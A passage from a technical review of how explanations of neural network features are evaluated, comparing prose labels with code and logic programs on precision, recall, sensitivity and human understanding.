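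Held-out data can show whether a program has merely been patched to fit the sentences its author has seen. Suppose a program is right on 90 of 100 sentences, and its author adds a special case for each of the other ten. It now scores 100% on those sentences, but it will still get about ten wrong in a new set of 100, because the special cases are unlikely to occur again. Once the author uses the new sentences to write more patches, those sentences can no longer test how well the program works on unseen text, and the next version needs another fresh set. Researchers can measure a feature on as much text as they like, so they don't have to run out of test sentences.

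A penalty on length, like the ones for logical rules, deals with the patches directly, because each addition has to correct enough errors to offset its length. If both are measured in bits, identifying one wrong sentence out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The condition about wards is 30 characters long and takes 180 bits at 6 bits per character, so it is worth adding only if it corrects more than 18 errors in 1,000 sentences. It might do so in a collection of hospital notices, where it would express something real about when the feature does not activate, but it almost certainly would not in a collection of novels.

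An explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. "Clock times" takes 11 characters in English because readers already know what clock times are, while a regular expression has to spell out the digits and the colon. A researcher can use length to choose between two programs, or between two sentences, but a sentence may be shorter than a program only because it relies more on what its reader already knows.

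Prose explanations need the same discipline, since revision can turn them into lists too. One SAGE explanation lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", then excludes plurals, other cities ending in "-stadt", and near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". These exclusions are like special cases patched into a Python function. The explanation may be accurate, since a feature in an early layer could well respond to a few letter combinations, but only testing it on new words would show whether it is more than a record of earlier tests.

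Prose also allows vague exceptions that code does not. The final SAGE description of the "can't" feature ends with "moderate activations with occasional spillover". No text could refute that phrase, because any unexpected firing counts as spillover and the absence of one is consistent with "occasional". "Related to" and "particularly" can have the same effect. A programmer who wanted to allow for stray firings would have to specify where they occur or give them a probability that others could check.

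The opposite problem arises when a program has the right idea but gets a trivial detail wrong, such as the reversed steps in the FIND example. Scoring by exact match rates such a program no higher than one written at random. Reporting the share of correct outputs shows that it is partly right, since the two versions of that function agree on strings without an "a". Researchers can also check how small a change would repair the program. If swapping two steps corrects every error on fresh inputs, the explainer had found the rule and made a slip, whereas a repair that takes ten special cases means it had not found the rule.

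Readers can understand a prose explanation despite small mistakes because they fill in what the writer probably meant. This is useful when people are still exploring what a feature might do. It becomes a problem when the evaluator model silently corrects a wrong description, because the score then reflects the evaluator's knowledge as well as the description.

### Thresholds and test data

Even if an explanation picks out a fixed set of inputs, someone has to decide what counts as firing before that set can be compared with the inputs on which the feature fires. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at zero, while SAGE sets it at half of the highest activation among its examples. Suppose that a feature reaches 10 and 9 on two sentences with "can't", 2 on a sentence with "cannot", and 0 on one with "won't". With the threshold at half of the maximum, the explanation "can't" has perfect precision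 and recall. With the threshold at zero, its recall falls to 2/3. A program that looks for the string "can't" gets the same scores as the English label, and neither determines which threshold is right.

A program that predicts the activation itself would avoid the threshold, but someone would then have to decide how large an error refutes it.

The choice of texts matters as much as the threshold, and it affects the explanation before any testing. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts to activate a chosen direction. For 512 SAE features, an explainer wrote one set of descriptions from these artificial texts and another from ordinary text on which the features fire. A judge then applied both sets to new passages. It recognised 71% of the activating passages with the descriptions based on ordinary text,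 but only 38% with those based on artificial texts. However, it was better at rejecting passages on which the features did not fire when it used the descriptions based on artificial texts. Which set a researcher would prefer therefore depends on whether they tested only for missed firings or only for false positives.

An explainer that writes code from the same examples would face the same choice. If "can't" appears in a complaint in every example, the explainer may write a program that looks for complaints. The program will run without error and give everyone the same wrong answers, and the mistake will show only if someone tests the program on "can't" in a cheerful sentence.

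## How much of what features do can each kind of explanation cover?

An explanation can be right about every text it picks out and still miss most of a feature's firings. Coverage can mean the share of a feature's firings that an explanation predicts (its recall) or the share of a network's features that get a good explanation. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a narrow method predicts 90% of the firings of 40 out of 100 features and none of the firings of the other 60, while a broad method predicts half the firings of each of the 100. The broad method has the higher average recall (0.50 against 0.36), but if a good explanation needs a recall of at least 0.8, the narrow method covers 40% of the features and the broad method covers none.

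### Neuron to Graph as a score for SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used simple programs to measure coverage because using prose would have cost too much. They trained SAEs of many sizes at OpenAI, including one with 16 million features for GPT-4, and wanted to know whether the features had simple explanations with both high precision and high recall. Prose explanations tend to be too broad, and the usual scores hardly penalise this. The problem is worse in larger SAEs, whose features fire less often and on more specific things.

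To measure precision, a researcher has to find texts where the explanation predicts that the feature will fire. If a description matches one token in 100,000, an evaluator model has to process about 10 million tokens to find 100 matches for one feature. A program can search the same text for fixed sequences of tokens with a tiny fraction of the compute.

Gao and colleagues therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph. It still shortens each text and adds wildcards, but it also inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether position in the text matters. They built each graph from up to 16 random firings of the feature and tested recall on another 16.

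Foote and colleagues had built and tested their graphs on only the strongest activations, so this test, which uses random firings, is harder. The results varied widely between features. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

Recall also depended on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, every positive value counts as a firing, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. With the same number of features and a similar number active at once, recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs, and precision was less than 10% lower. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious firings. The explanation method was the same for both types, so the higher recall came from the cleaner features.

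Features were generally easiest to explain in earlier layers, as Foote and colleagues had found for neurons, and in SAEs with many features and few active at once. An SAE with 2,048 features, 512 of them active on each token, was an exception, but its high score is misleading. Many of its features fire on a large share of all text, so a pattern that matches almost anything predicts them accurately without explaining what they detect.

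Low scores are also hard to interpret because Neuron to Graph captures only very simple patterns. Its results therefore give a rough lower limit on how many features a program could explain.

### Strong and weak activations

Most explanations start from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. These are easy to summarise because they tend to resemble one another, but they make up a small part of what the feature responds to. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied looks like an almost perfect detector of Arabic when judged by its strongest activations, but a poor one when judged by its weakest.

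Mu and Andreas explained only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied logical formulas to all of a neuron's nonzero activations. They sorted the activations into five ranges by k-means clustering, which groups similar values, and searched for a formula of three labels for each range.

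The original search takes about an hour per neuron, so running five searches would be impractical. The new search uses the sizes and positions of the labelled areas to estimate the highest IoU a formula could have, and skips the formula if this estimate is too low for it to be selected. The estimate never falls below the true value, so the search still finds the best formula within the beam. The new search computes the exact IoU of 129 formulas on average instead of 39,656, and takes under two minutes.

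The table gives averages for the last layer of ResNet-18. Recall is the share of the neuron's activity in that range falling inside the labelled area, and precision is the share of the labelled area where the neuron's activation is in that range.

| Activation range | Recall | Precision | IoU | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 37% |
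| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0% |

Most explanations of the weakest activations are formulas such as `black OR blue OR grey`, which have high recall because they match part of almost every picture. The search returned the same kind of formula for networks that had never been trained, so La Rosa and colleagues treat it as a default that appears when activations follow no pattern. The high recall therefore reveals almost nothing about the neurons. For the strongest activations, the formulas refer to particular things but cover only 22% of the activity.

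Some neurons keep a consistent theme across activation ranges, such as one that responds to streets in more specific settings as its activation rises. Others respond to unrelated things in different ranges, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated things somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. These judgements are subjective, and the 85% figure depends on whether the default formulas count as unrelated to the rest. Ignoring weak activations would lower it, but preliminary experiments suggested that the network uses several ranges to make decisions.

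### When the feature is at fault

If an explanation predicts that a feature will fire and it doesn't, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable. To separate these two possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test features without using explanations. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a feature fires and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

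One study tested 2,061 features of a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Most of their descriptions did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

GPT-4.1-mini may have missed what the passages had in common, so Tian and colleagues asked human judges to compare new passages with a feature's examples, without telling them where each passage came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, the judges called 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. People could therefore see almost no difference between passages that activated these features and passages that didn't.

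This limits the precision of any explanation, in prose or in code. If a feature fires on 86% of the texts that fit its examples, an explanation that picks out exactly the texts that fit has a precision of about 0.86. That share, the feature's sensitivity, averaged 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the limit is lower in larger SAEs. These figures may be too high, because the test excluded rare features and those that need a long context. In the largest SAEs, it excluded 79% of the sample.

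Arguably, an explanation should describe a feature as it is, including its gaps. This is possible when the gaps follow a rule. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire where a more specific one does. A feature for mathematics might not fire on algebra because algebra has its own feature, and "mathematics except algebra" would describe it correctly. A program would need only one extra condition. But nobody can write that condition if the gaps follow no visible rule.

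Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found one reason why gaps in a feature's firing can look arbitrary. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores fire. Suppose that k is 3 and a feature has the third-highest score, 2.1, just ahead of another feature at 2.0. If rewording the sentence swaps the two scores, the first feature stops firing, although its own score has hardly changed. To predict whether a feature fires, a program that reads only the text would also have to predict the scores of other features.

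They tested this by paraphrasing texts and checking whether features in SAEs trained on GPT-2 still fired. Features whose scores were closest to the cut-off stopped firing 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Among features that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when k, the number of features active at once, rose from 32 to 128. The total number of features in the SAE made little difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider and rose slightly when more features were active at once. The studies used different SAEs, texts and selections of features, so it is unclear which result is more general.

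A paraphrase is also a less certain test than a new passage, because a feature that detects a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Still, when they trained SAEs to keep active features ranked above their close competitors, the sensitivity of the less common features rose by 8.8 percentage points, so at least some of the failures came from how the SAE was trained.

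### Polysemantic features

If 40% of a feature's firings are on dates, 30% on recipes and 30% on surnames, the explanation "dates" has a recall of at most 0.4. Both forms can cover all three, since a program can join three tests with OR and a sentence can list three things. When a language model writes them, programs and sentences tend to fail in different ways.

Patterns can grow into long lists of alternatives. Boggust and colleagues give the readable example `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but another feature's semantic regex is a chain that includes "by", "(", "last", "then" and "->", all in the context of "syntax". Prose explainers more often give only one of the meanings, or a phrase vague enough to include them all.

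Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) by writing several descriptions per feature. They took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorted them by meaning into five clusters, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster separately. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly responding to a single thing, the new descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

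They score a description by having a language model write texts that fit it, then estimating the probability that such a text activates the feature more than a control text does. The table's single descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues, and those for the other models come from a method introduced in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025).

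| Features | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five inflates the score. On GPT-2 XL, even descriptions borrowed from other neurons reached 0.65 this way, slightly above the single descriptions, so the real gain for those neurons is from 0.65 to 0.85, which is still large. But the score only measures whether the predicted firings happen, not what share of the feature's firings the five descriptions cover together, and covering more of them is the main reason for having five.

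Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons have more reliable descriptions than SAE features. Their formula may exaggerate the difference, because it gives no credit for ties. An SAE feature doesn't fire on most text, so many comparisons are ties at zero. A feature that fired on half the texts written to match its description and on no control text would score 0.5, which looks like guessing even though it fired only on matching texts.

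### Abstract features and programs that call a model

Some features respond to something that no short list of strings captures. Gao and colleagues found GPT-4 features that fire on the same concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. Sarcasm is even harder to capture with a list of strings, though prose can name it in one word. "Great, the train is late again" is probably sarcastic and "Great, the train is on time" probably isn't, because people want trains to be on time.

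The usual remedy is to let the program call something that can make the judgement. A parser can identify the subject of a sentence. An embedding model can show whether a word is close in meaning to "train". A language model can answer a question:

```python
PRAISE = r"\b(great|lovely|brilliant|fantastic)\b"

def fires(text):
    return (bool(re.search(PRAISE, text.lower()))
            and ask_model("Is the speaker being sarcastic?", text))
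```

Each of these gives up some certainty. A parser makes mistakes, especially on unusual text, but its categories have published definitions. With embeddings, someone has to choose a similarity threshold, and no definition determines what it should be. Using a language model brings back the problems of an evaluator model. Even if a researcher keeps the model, prompt and settings fixed, nobody can tell from the code which texts the function accepts.

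Failures also become harder to interpret. If the feature does not fire on a text that the function accepts, the feature may detect something other than sarcasm, or the language model may have mistaken a sincere remark for a sarcastic one. Someone would have to read the text to tell which. With the regular expression alone, a failed prediction shows that the pattern is wrong.

The fixed part of the program is still useful because most features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the language model accepts all 100 but also 1% of the others. That adds 999 false positives, so precision is 0.09. Now suppose the word list rules out 95% of the other passages and loses 20 of the real firings. About 50 false positives remain, so precision rises to 80/130, or 0.62, while recall falls from 1 to 0.8. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since a model is most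 likely to misjudge passages with words of praise.

Calling a model helps only if someone can name the property. Some parts of a network may have no short explanation, either as a program or as prose, which may be why even the best programs Hayes and colleagues found fit some attention heads poorly.

### Graded activations

Precision and recall ignore how strongly a feature fires. Prose seldom specifies the strength, beyond phrases such as "especially in legal text", whereas a program can return a number. The formulas of La Rosa and colleagues come close to predicting strength, since each covers a range of activations. But the search finds each formula separately, so a pixel can satisfy the formulas for two ranges, and then nothing determines which activation to predict.

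Neuron to Graph does return a single number, and Gao and colleagues used it to test how much of GPT-2 small the patterns explain. They multiply each feature's predicted activation s by the constant that brings it closest to the actual activation a. Minimising the average of (a − cs)² gives

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

where E stands for the average over tokens. Suppose that the predictions on three tokens are 4, 4 and 0, and the actual activations are 2, 0 and 3. Then c = 8/32 = 0.25, and the rescaled predictions are 1, 1 and 0. The false positive on the second token pulls down the prediction for the first, and no constant can repair the miss on the third.

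They then replaced the features' activations with these predictions, rebuilt the model's internal activity from them, and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token. This measure combines both kinds of coverage in one number and gives more weight to errors on features that matter more to the output. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring tokens did, and the results were better for SAEs with more features and fewer of them active at once.

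Doing the same with prose would be far more expensive, because an evaluator model would need to judge every feature on every token.

### What a feature does to the output

Everything so far concerns the inputs that make a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When it is active, the model is more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature is related to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A program or a sentence could correctly predict every firing of this feature without mentioning war.

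They use two methods to describe the output side. One multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and w has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The highest entries correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes most. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes random text, then records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a description from the list of tokens.

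To test whether a description captures a feature's effect on output, researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A judge then picks the texts that match the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 SAE features, descriptions based on activating inputs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for two methods based on outputs. The input method did better on a test of which inputs activate neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, scoring 86% compared with 71% and 74% for the output methods. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

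A feature's input and output descriptions often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 features and found them similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that fit together, as in the war example. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so ordinary labels may disagree more often.

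Looking at outputs can also help researchers explain more features. "Dead" features never fire on the texts researchers have collected, so the usual pipeline has nothing to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features in one set of SAEs and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts were the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. These features can therefore fire, but they may not do so in ordinary writing.

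Lists of output tokens are precise, but many features have no coherent list. Liu and Deng found that the share of features with one varies with depth. In the Gemma-2 models, it is high in the first and last layers and lower between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rises with depth from almost zero to over half. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but changing the cut-offs had little effect on the overall pattern. They also point out that a feature can affect where the next layer attends without promoting any recognisable group of tokens.

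*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates prose from a feature's direction alone, as He and colleagues did with SAEExplainer. With its largest training set, the best model agreed with the existing Neuronpedia label for 52% of a sample of new features. For a layer near the end of the same model, the highest figure was 27%. Both the existing labels and those used in training come from activating inputs, so agreement cannot show whether the new descriptions capture a feature's effect on the output.

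### Prose and code on the same features

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of prose and ordinary code on the same SAE features. Boggust and colleagues come closest, but a language model applies both their patterns and the prose. Results from separate studies cannot replace a direct comparison because they tested different things. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited prose descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, and included only descriptions that had already scored well. Gao and colleagues tested Neuron to Graph, whose patterns cannot call a parser or a language model, on random firings of SAE features.

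A fair comparison would give both explainers the same examples, drawn from the whole range of activations, and test both on the same new text. It would also need each feature's sensitivity, which is the share of suitable texts on which the feature fires. If a program and a prose explanation both had a precision of 0.6 on a feature with a sensitivity of 0.6, neither could do much better. If the feature's sensitivity were 0.95, the same precision would mean that both explanations were too broad.

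## Which do people understand and use better?

Most scores for feature explanations come from evaluator models, not people, so a high score doesn't show that someone who reads the explanation will know when the feature fires. In 1988, machine learning pioneer Donald Michie described three grades of learner, the highest of which provides a test of human understanding. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner can also teach its rule to people, who then do better on the task than people who studied only the training data.

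Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) turned the highest grade into a measurement in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. People briefly study either the examples or the learned rule, then answer questions about new cases. Later experiments express the result as a difference:

effect of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score with the examples alone

A negative result means that the explanation made people's predictions worse. To apply this measure to a feature, researchers could show one group the sentences on which the feature fires most strongly and show another group the feature's label. Both groups would then predict which new sentences make the feature fire. If the first group predicted 75% of the sentences correctly and the second 85%, the label's effect would be 10 percentage points. Even a perfect label would have no effect if the examples already made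 the rule obvious.

The experiments that have used this test come from inductive logic programming (ILP). In most of them, people saw words and pictures that researchers had derived from a learned rule. Only Muggleton and colleagues showed people the code itself, so only their results are direct evidence of whether people can understand programs.

### Students who read logic programs

Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates who already knew Prolog, the language the rules were written in. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a reaction between invented chemicals so that the students couldn't recognise it from everyday knowledge. An ILP system learned the relation from a few examples.

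One group of 22 students saw the same examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The other 21 then answered seven questions about new cases and got 1.76 right on average. After reading the learned rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set. Another group of 21 students read the rules without first trying to work them out, and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

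Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average. The students who had seen only examples scored below that, presumably because many left questions blank or answered "don't know". Part of the gain may therefore come from students being more willing to answer. Practice may have helped too, but it can't explain the whole gain, because students who had no practice also scored well above 1.76.

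This is good evidence that a program can teach people something they could not find for themselves, if they know the language it is written in. No group read the rule in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether prose would have taught it better.

#### Names and length

In another experiment, the same researchers asked what makes a program hard to read. They gave 78 students four programs about a family tree, each defining a relation called only `p`. Some versions used a helper, `p1`, as in this definition of "grandparent":

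```
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

A reader who notices that `p1` means "parent" can read the first line as "parent of a parent". Without `p1`, the program needs four clauses, one for each combination of father and mother. The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a meaningful name for `p`.

| Relation | Clauses without helper | Clauses with helper | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score with a wrong name |
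|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program is only half as long as the longer version of "great-grandparent", so length is a poor guide to how hard a program is to understand. "Ancestor" is recursive. The definition of `p` uses `p`, so a reader has to follow it through an unknown number of steps. The helper cuts "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three, but even there the improvement was only marginally significant and appeared only in the most difficult condition.

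Some students saw rules with the familiar names `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. The researchers report that the familiar names made the programs easier to understand. This matters for machine-written explanations of features, because when a Python function calls `is_unit_of_weight`, the plain English in that name helps the reader a good deal. The rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted for later layers of GPT-2 small refer to other SAE features, which are as hard to interpret as `q1` until someone labels them.

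Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, about a third of the 16 students made notes on their question sheets, and some of the notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, without being told to. People with programming experience may understand a program partly by finding a short description of it in words. But the correlation could also arise because working through the questions helps students find the name. In the main experiment, telling students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

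### Rules turned into words and pictures

#### The island game

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations can make people worse at a task. Participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board shows three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match those of noughts and crosses, but people are less likely to recognise the game and play from memory.

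An ILP system learned when a position is a win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two moves fits in one clause:

```
win_2(S,T) :- move(S,T),
              number_of_pairs(T,x,2),
              number_of_pairs(T,o,0).
```

A pair is two of a player's marks in a winning combination whose remaining cell is empty. The rule is to make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins on the next turn.

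Participants never saw this code. They all answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions for which they learned the correct move, and then answered 15 more. During training, half of them also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers made from the rules with some adjustments by hand. The main analysis covers 58 people from an online labour market, 29 in each group. It excludes 32 others whose first scores were unusually high or low.

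The explanations had a different effect at each level of difficulty:

- For wins in one move, they made no significant difference.
- For wins in two moves, people who had seen them did better than those who had not (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, people who had seen them did worse than before (p = 0.005), although both groups had started at the same level.

Stating a rule is harder than using it. Thirty participants described the strategies behind their moves. For two-move wins, people who had seen explanations gave only two high-quality descriptions out of 37, and the others gave one out of 33. Nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move win. Asking readers to restate a label would therefore be a harder test than asking them to predict new cases.

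#### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the three results with a "cognitive window". A rule falls within this window only if it is simple enough to learn and saves people enough work when they apply it.

For the limit on complexity, they treat a learner as someone who searches through possible rules. If a group of people can take in at most n clauses, the number of candidates they can search is

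B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of templates that a clause can follow, p is the number of predicates, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of candidates by 4 × 2³ = 32. From people's written descriptions, the researchers estimated that the online participants could manage two clauses, which gives 1,024 candidates, and that students could manage four, which gives about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion. If the search space exceeds the limit, the theory predicts that an explanation will do harm, because people learn part of the rule and make mistakes with it.

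The researchers measure how much work a rule saves by adding up the symbols someone has to keep in mind while applying it, then comparing that total with the total for solving the problem using the fewest concepts. A board counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine cells. The rule for winning in one move saves nothing, because it amounts to "make a move that wins", which people would do anyway. The two-move rule saves work because people can count pairs instead of thinking through the opponent's replies.

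The idea is plausible, but one game is weak evidence for it. The researchers estimated the limit on clauses from how people described the hardest positions, then used that limit to explain why explanations failed on the same positions. They also had only three levels of difficulty, so the much simpler theory that long explanations confuse people would fit about as well. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to the adults' familiarity with the game and the amount of information the schoolchildren had to absorb.

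The theory is still useful for thinking about feature labels. A feature that fires on every "54" needs little explanation after a few examples. The rule for the neuron that fires on repeating sequences saves the reader much more work, because its examples contain unrelated tokens. Someone who reads a label with a dozen exceptions could learn only part of the rule yet feel confident in it. The window applies to prose as much as to code, since the harmful explanations contained no code.

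#### Teaching the parts first

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether the order of teaching matters. People learned to merge two sorted rows of fruit into one, and to sort an unsorted row, using a balance that compares two fruits at a time. Merging is a step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to average. They divided these people into four groups of about 20.

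People who learned to merge first were significantly better at sorting than those who learned to sort first (p = 0.001). Two of the groups also saw explanations of merging in words and pictures, again made from a learned program. These had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had expected this for merging, because following the learned rule takes no less effort than working out the answer directly.

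The explanations may have affected how people sorted. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of known sorting methods. Among people who learned to merge first, the group without explanations followed merge sort in 10% of the final tests, compared with 2.5% for the group with explanations. The group with explanations more often followed quick sort, another efficient method. With about 20 people in each group, a few individuals could account for these differences.

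The result for teaching order suggests a way to present complicated explanations of features. If a program checks for a number followed by a unit, a reader might learn more by seeing which words the `unit` test accepts before seeing the whole program. This is a guess, because nobody in the sorting study read a program. A prose explanation could also define its terms first.

#### Explanations from language models

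In the earlier studies, experts had to design the words and pictures for every task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, automated the work. An ILP system learned Prolog programs for finding faults in electrical circuits, two language models trained on code interpreted the programs, and another language model turned the interpretations into a plain English explanation. Three language models, including two that had also written explanations, then scored the explanations. The researchers picked explanations from the top quarter after checking them for errors.

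The programs find the most informative test. If one of eight gates is faulty, a test that splits the possible faults into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. Participants chose which test to run first in 15 problems, five each on circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. Their scores depended on how much information their choices would give. The training covered only circuits, so the other problems tested whether people could transfer the strategy.

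The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations from the language models, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. Both groups that read explanations also saw highlights that matched the programs' intermediate results. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the short expert explanations led to better scores on circuits than either learning alone or the language models' explanations. The researchers call this result exploratory. They divided the participants in several ways after finding nothing in the main test, which makes a chance finding more likely.

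The language-model judges had preferred the automated explanations to the templates experts had written for earlier studies. They were told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, criteria that can favor long answers. They also gave high scores to some explanations that did not account for the structure of the circuit and would have taught people the wrong strategy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the criteria would still leave out how much a person can absorb.

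The scores for feature labels have a similar weakness, since they depend on how well a language model can use a description. A model can read 140 characters as easily as 40 and is unlikely to do worse on the hundredth label than on the first. Long prose may therefore have a smaller advantage with human readers than it has on these tests.

### Semantic regexes and near misses

Boggust and colleagues tested 24 AI experts from their own organisation on descriptions of 12 features of GPT-2 Small. Each feature had a prose description, written with the prompt based on Paulo and colleagues, and a semantic regex, which combines exact strings, word forms and categories in a fixed notation. Each expert saw three features described in prose and three others described by semantic regexes. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should make it fire and one near miss, which almost fits the description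 but should not make the feature fire.

The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and computed

score = highest activation among the three phrases − activation on the near miss

If someone's phrases gave activations of 6, 4 and 0 and their near miss gave 1, their score would be 5, the highest activation minus the near miss's. The near miss is the most informative part, because writing one requires knowing where the feature stops firing. Using the highest activation is generous, since the person would still score 5 if the other two phrases had failed. The researchers chose it because the way a model splits text into tokens can weaken a response for reasons unrelated to meaning.

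People scored as well or better with the patterns on nine of the 12 features. The individual phrases show why more clearly than the scores do:

- **"Expected to".** One feature fires on forms of this phrase. Its pattern was `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. The prose added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future. One reader took this as part of the rule and wrote a near miss that mentioned the phrase without predicting anything. It activated the feature strongly.
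- **"p.m."** Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases. One person who saw the prose took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.
- **Days of the week.** This feature fires most strongly on a day's name inside a full sentence. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only a word such as "Monday", which activated it slightly. The prose said that the days indicate specific events, which led people to write longer phrases with higher activations.

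Extra detail misled a reader in the "expected to" case but helped readers with the days of the week. The pattern for the days correctly identified which words matter but left out that they should be part of a sentence. The prose left this out too, but it happened to prompt people to write sentences. Their higher scores may therefore reflect the kind of phrase they wrote more than how well they understood the feature.

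The comparison also sets short patterns against fairly long prose. The prose description "the phrase 'expected to', in any form" would probably have prevented the first mistake without any special notation. The circuit study's exploratory result supports this, since the explanations that seemed to help there were short prose. Comparing the patterns with equally short sentences would show whether the notation itself helps.

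#### How much a small study can show

About six people saw each feature in each form, so one unusual phrase could noticeably change an average. If the two forms were equally good and ties were impossible, patterns would still do better on at least nine of 12 features about 7% of the time. The researchers counted ties in favour of patterns, which makes such a result more likely. Boggust and colleagues say they wanted insight into how experts read the descriptions rather than a precise estimate, and they suggest larger studies to measure the benefit.

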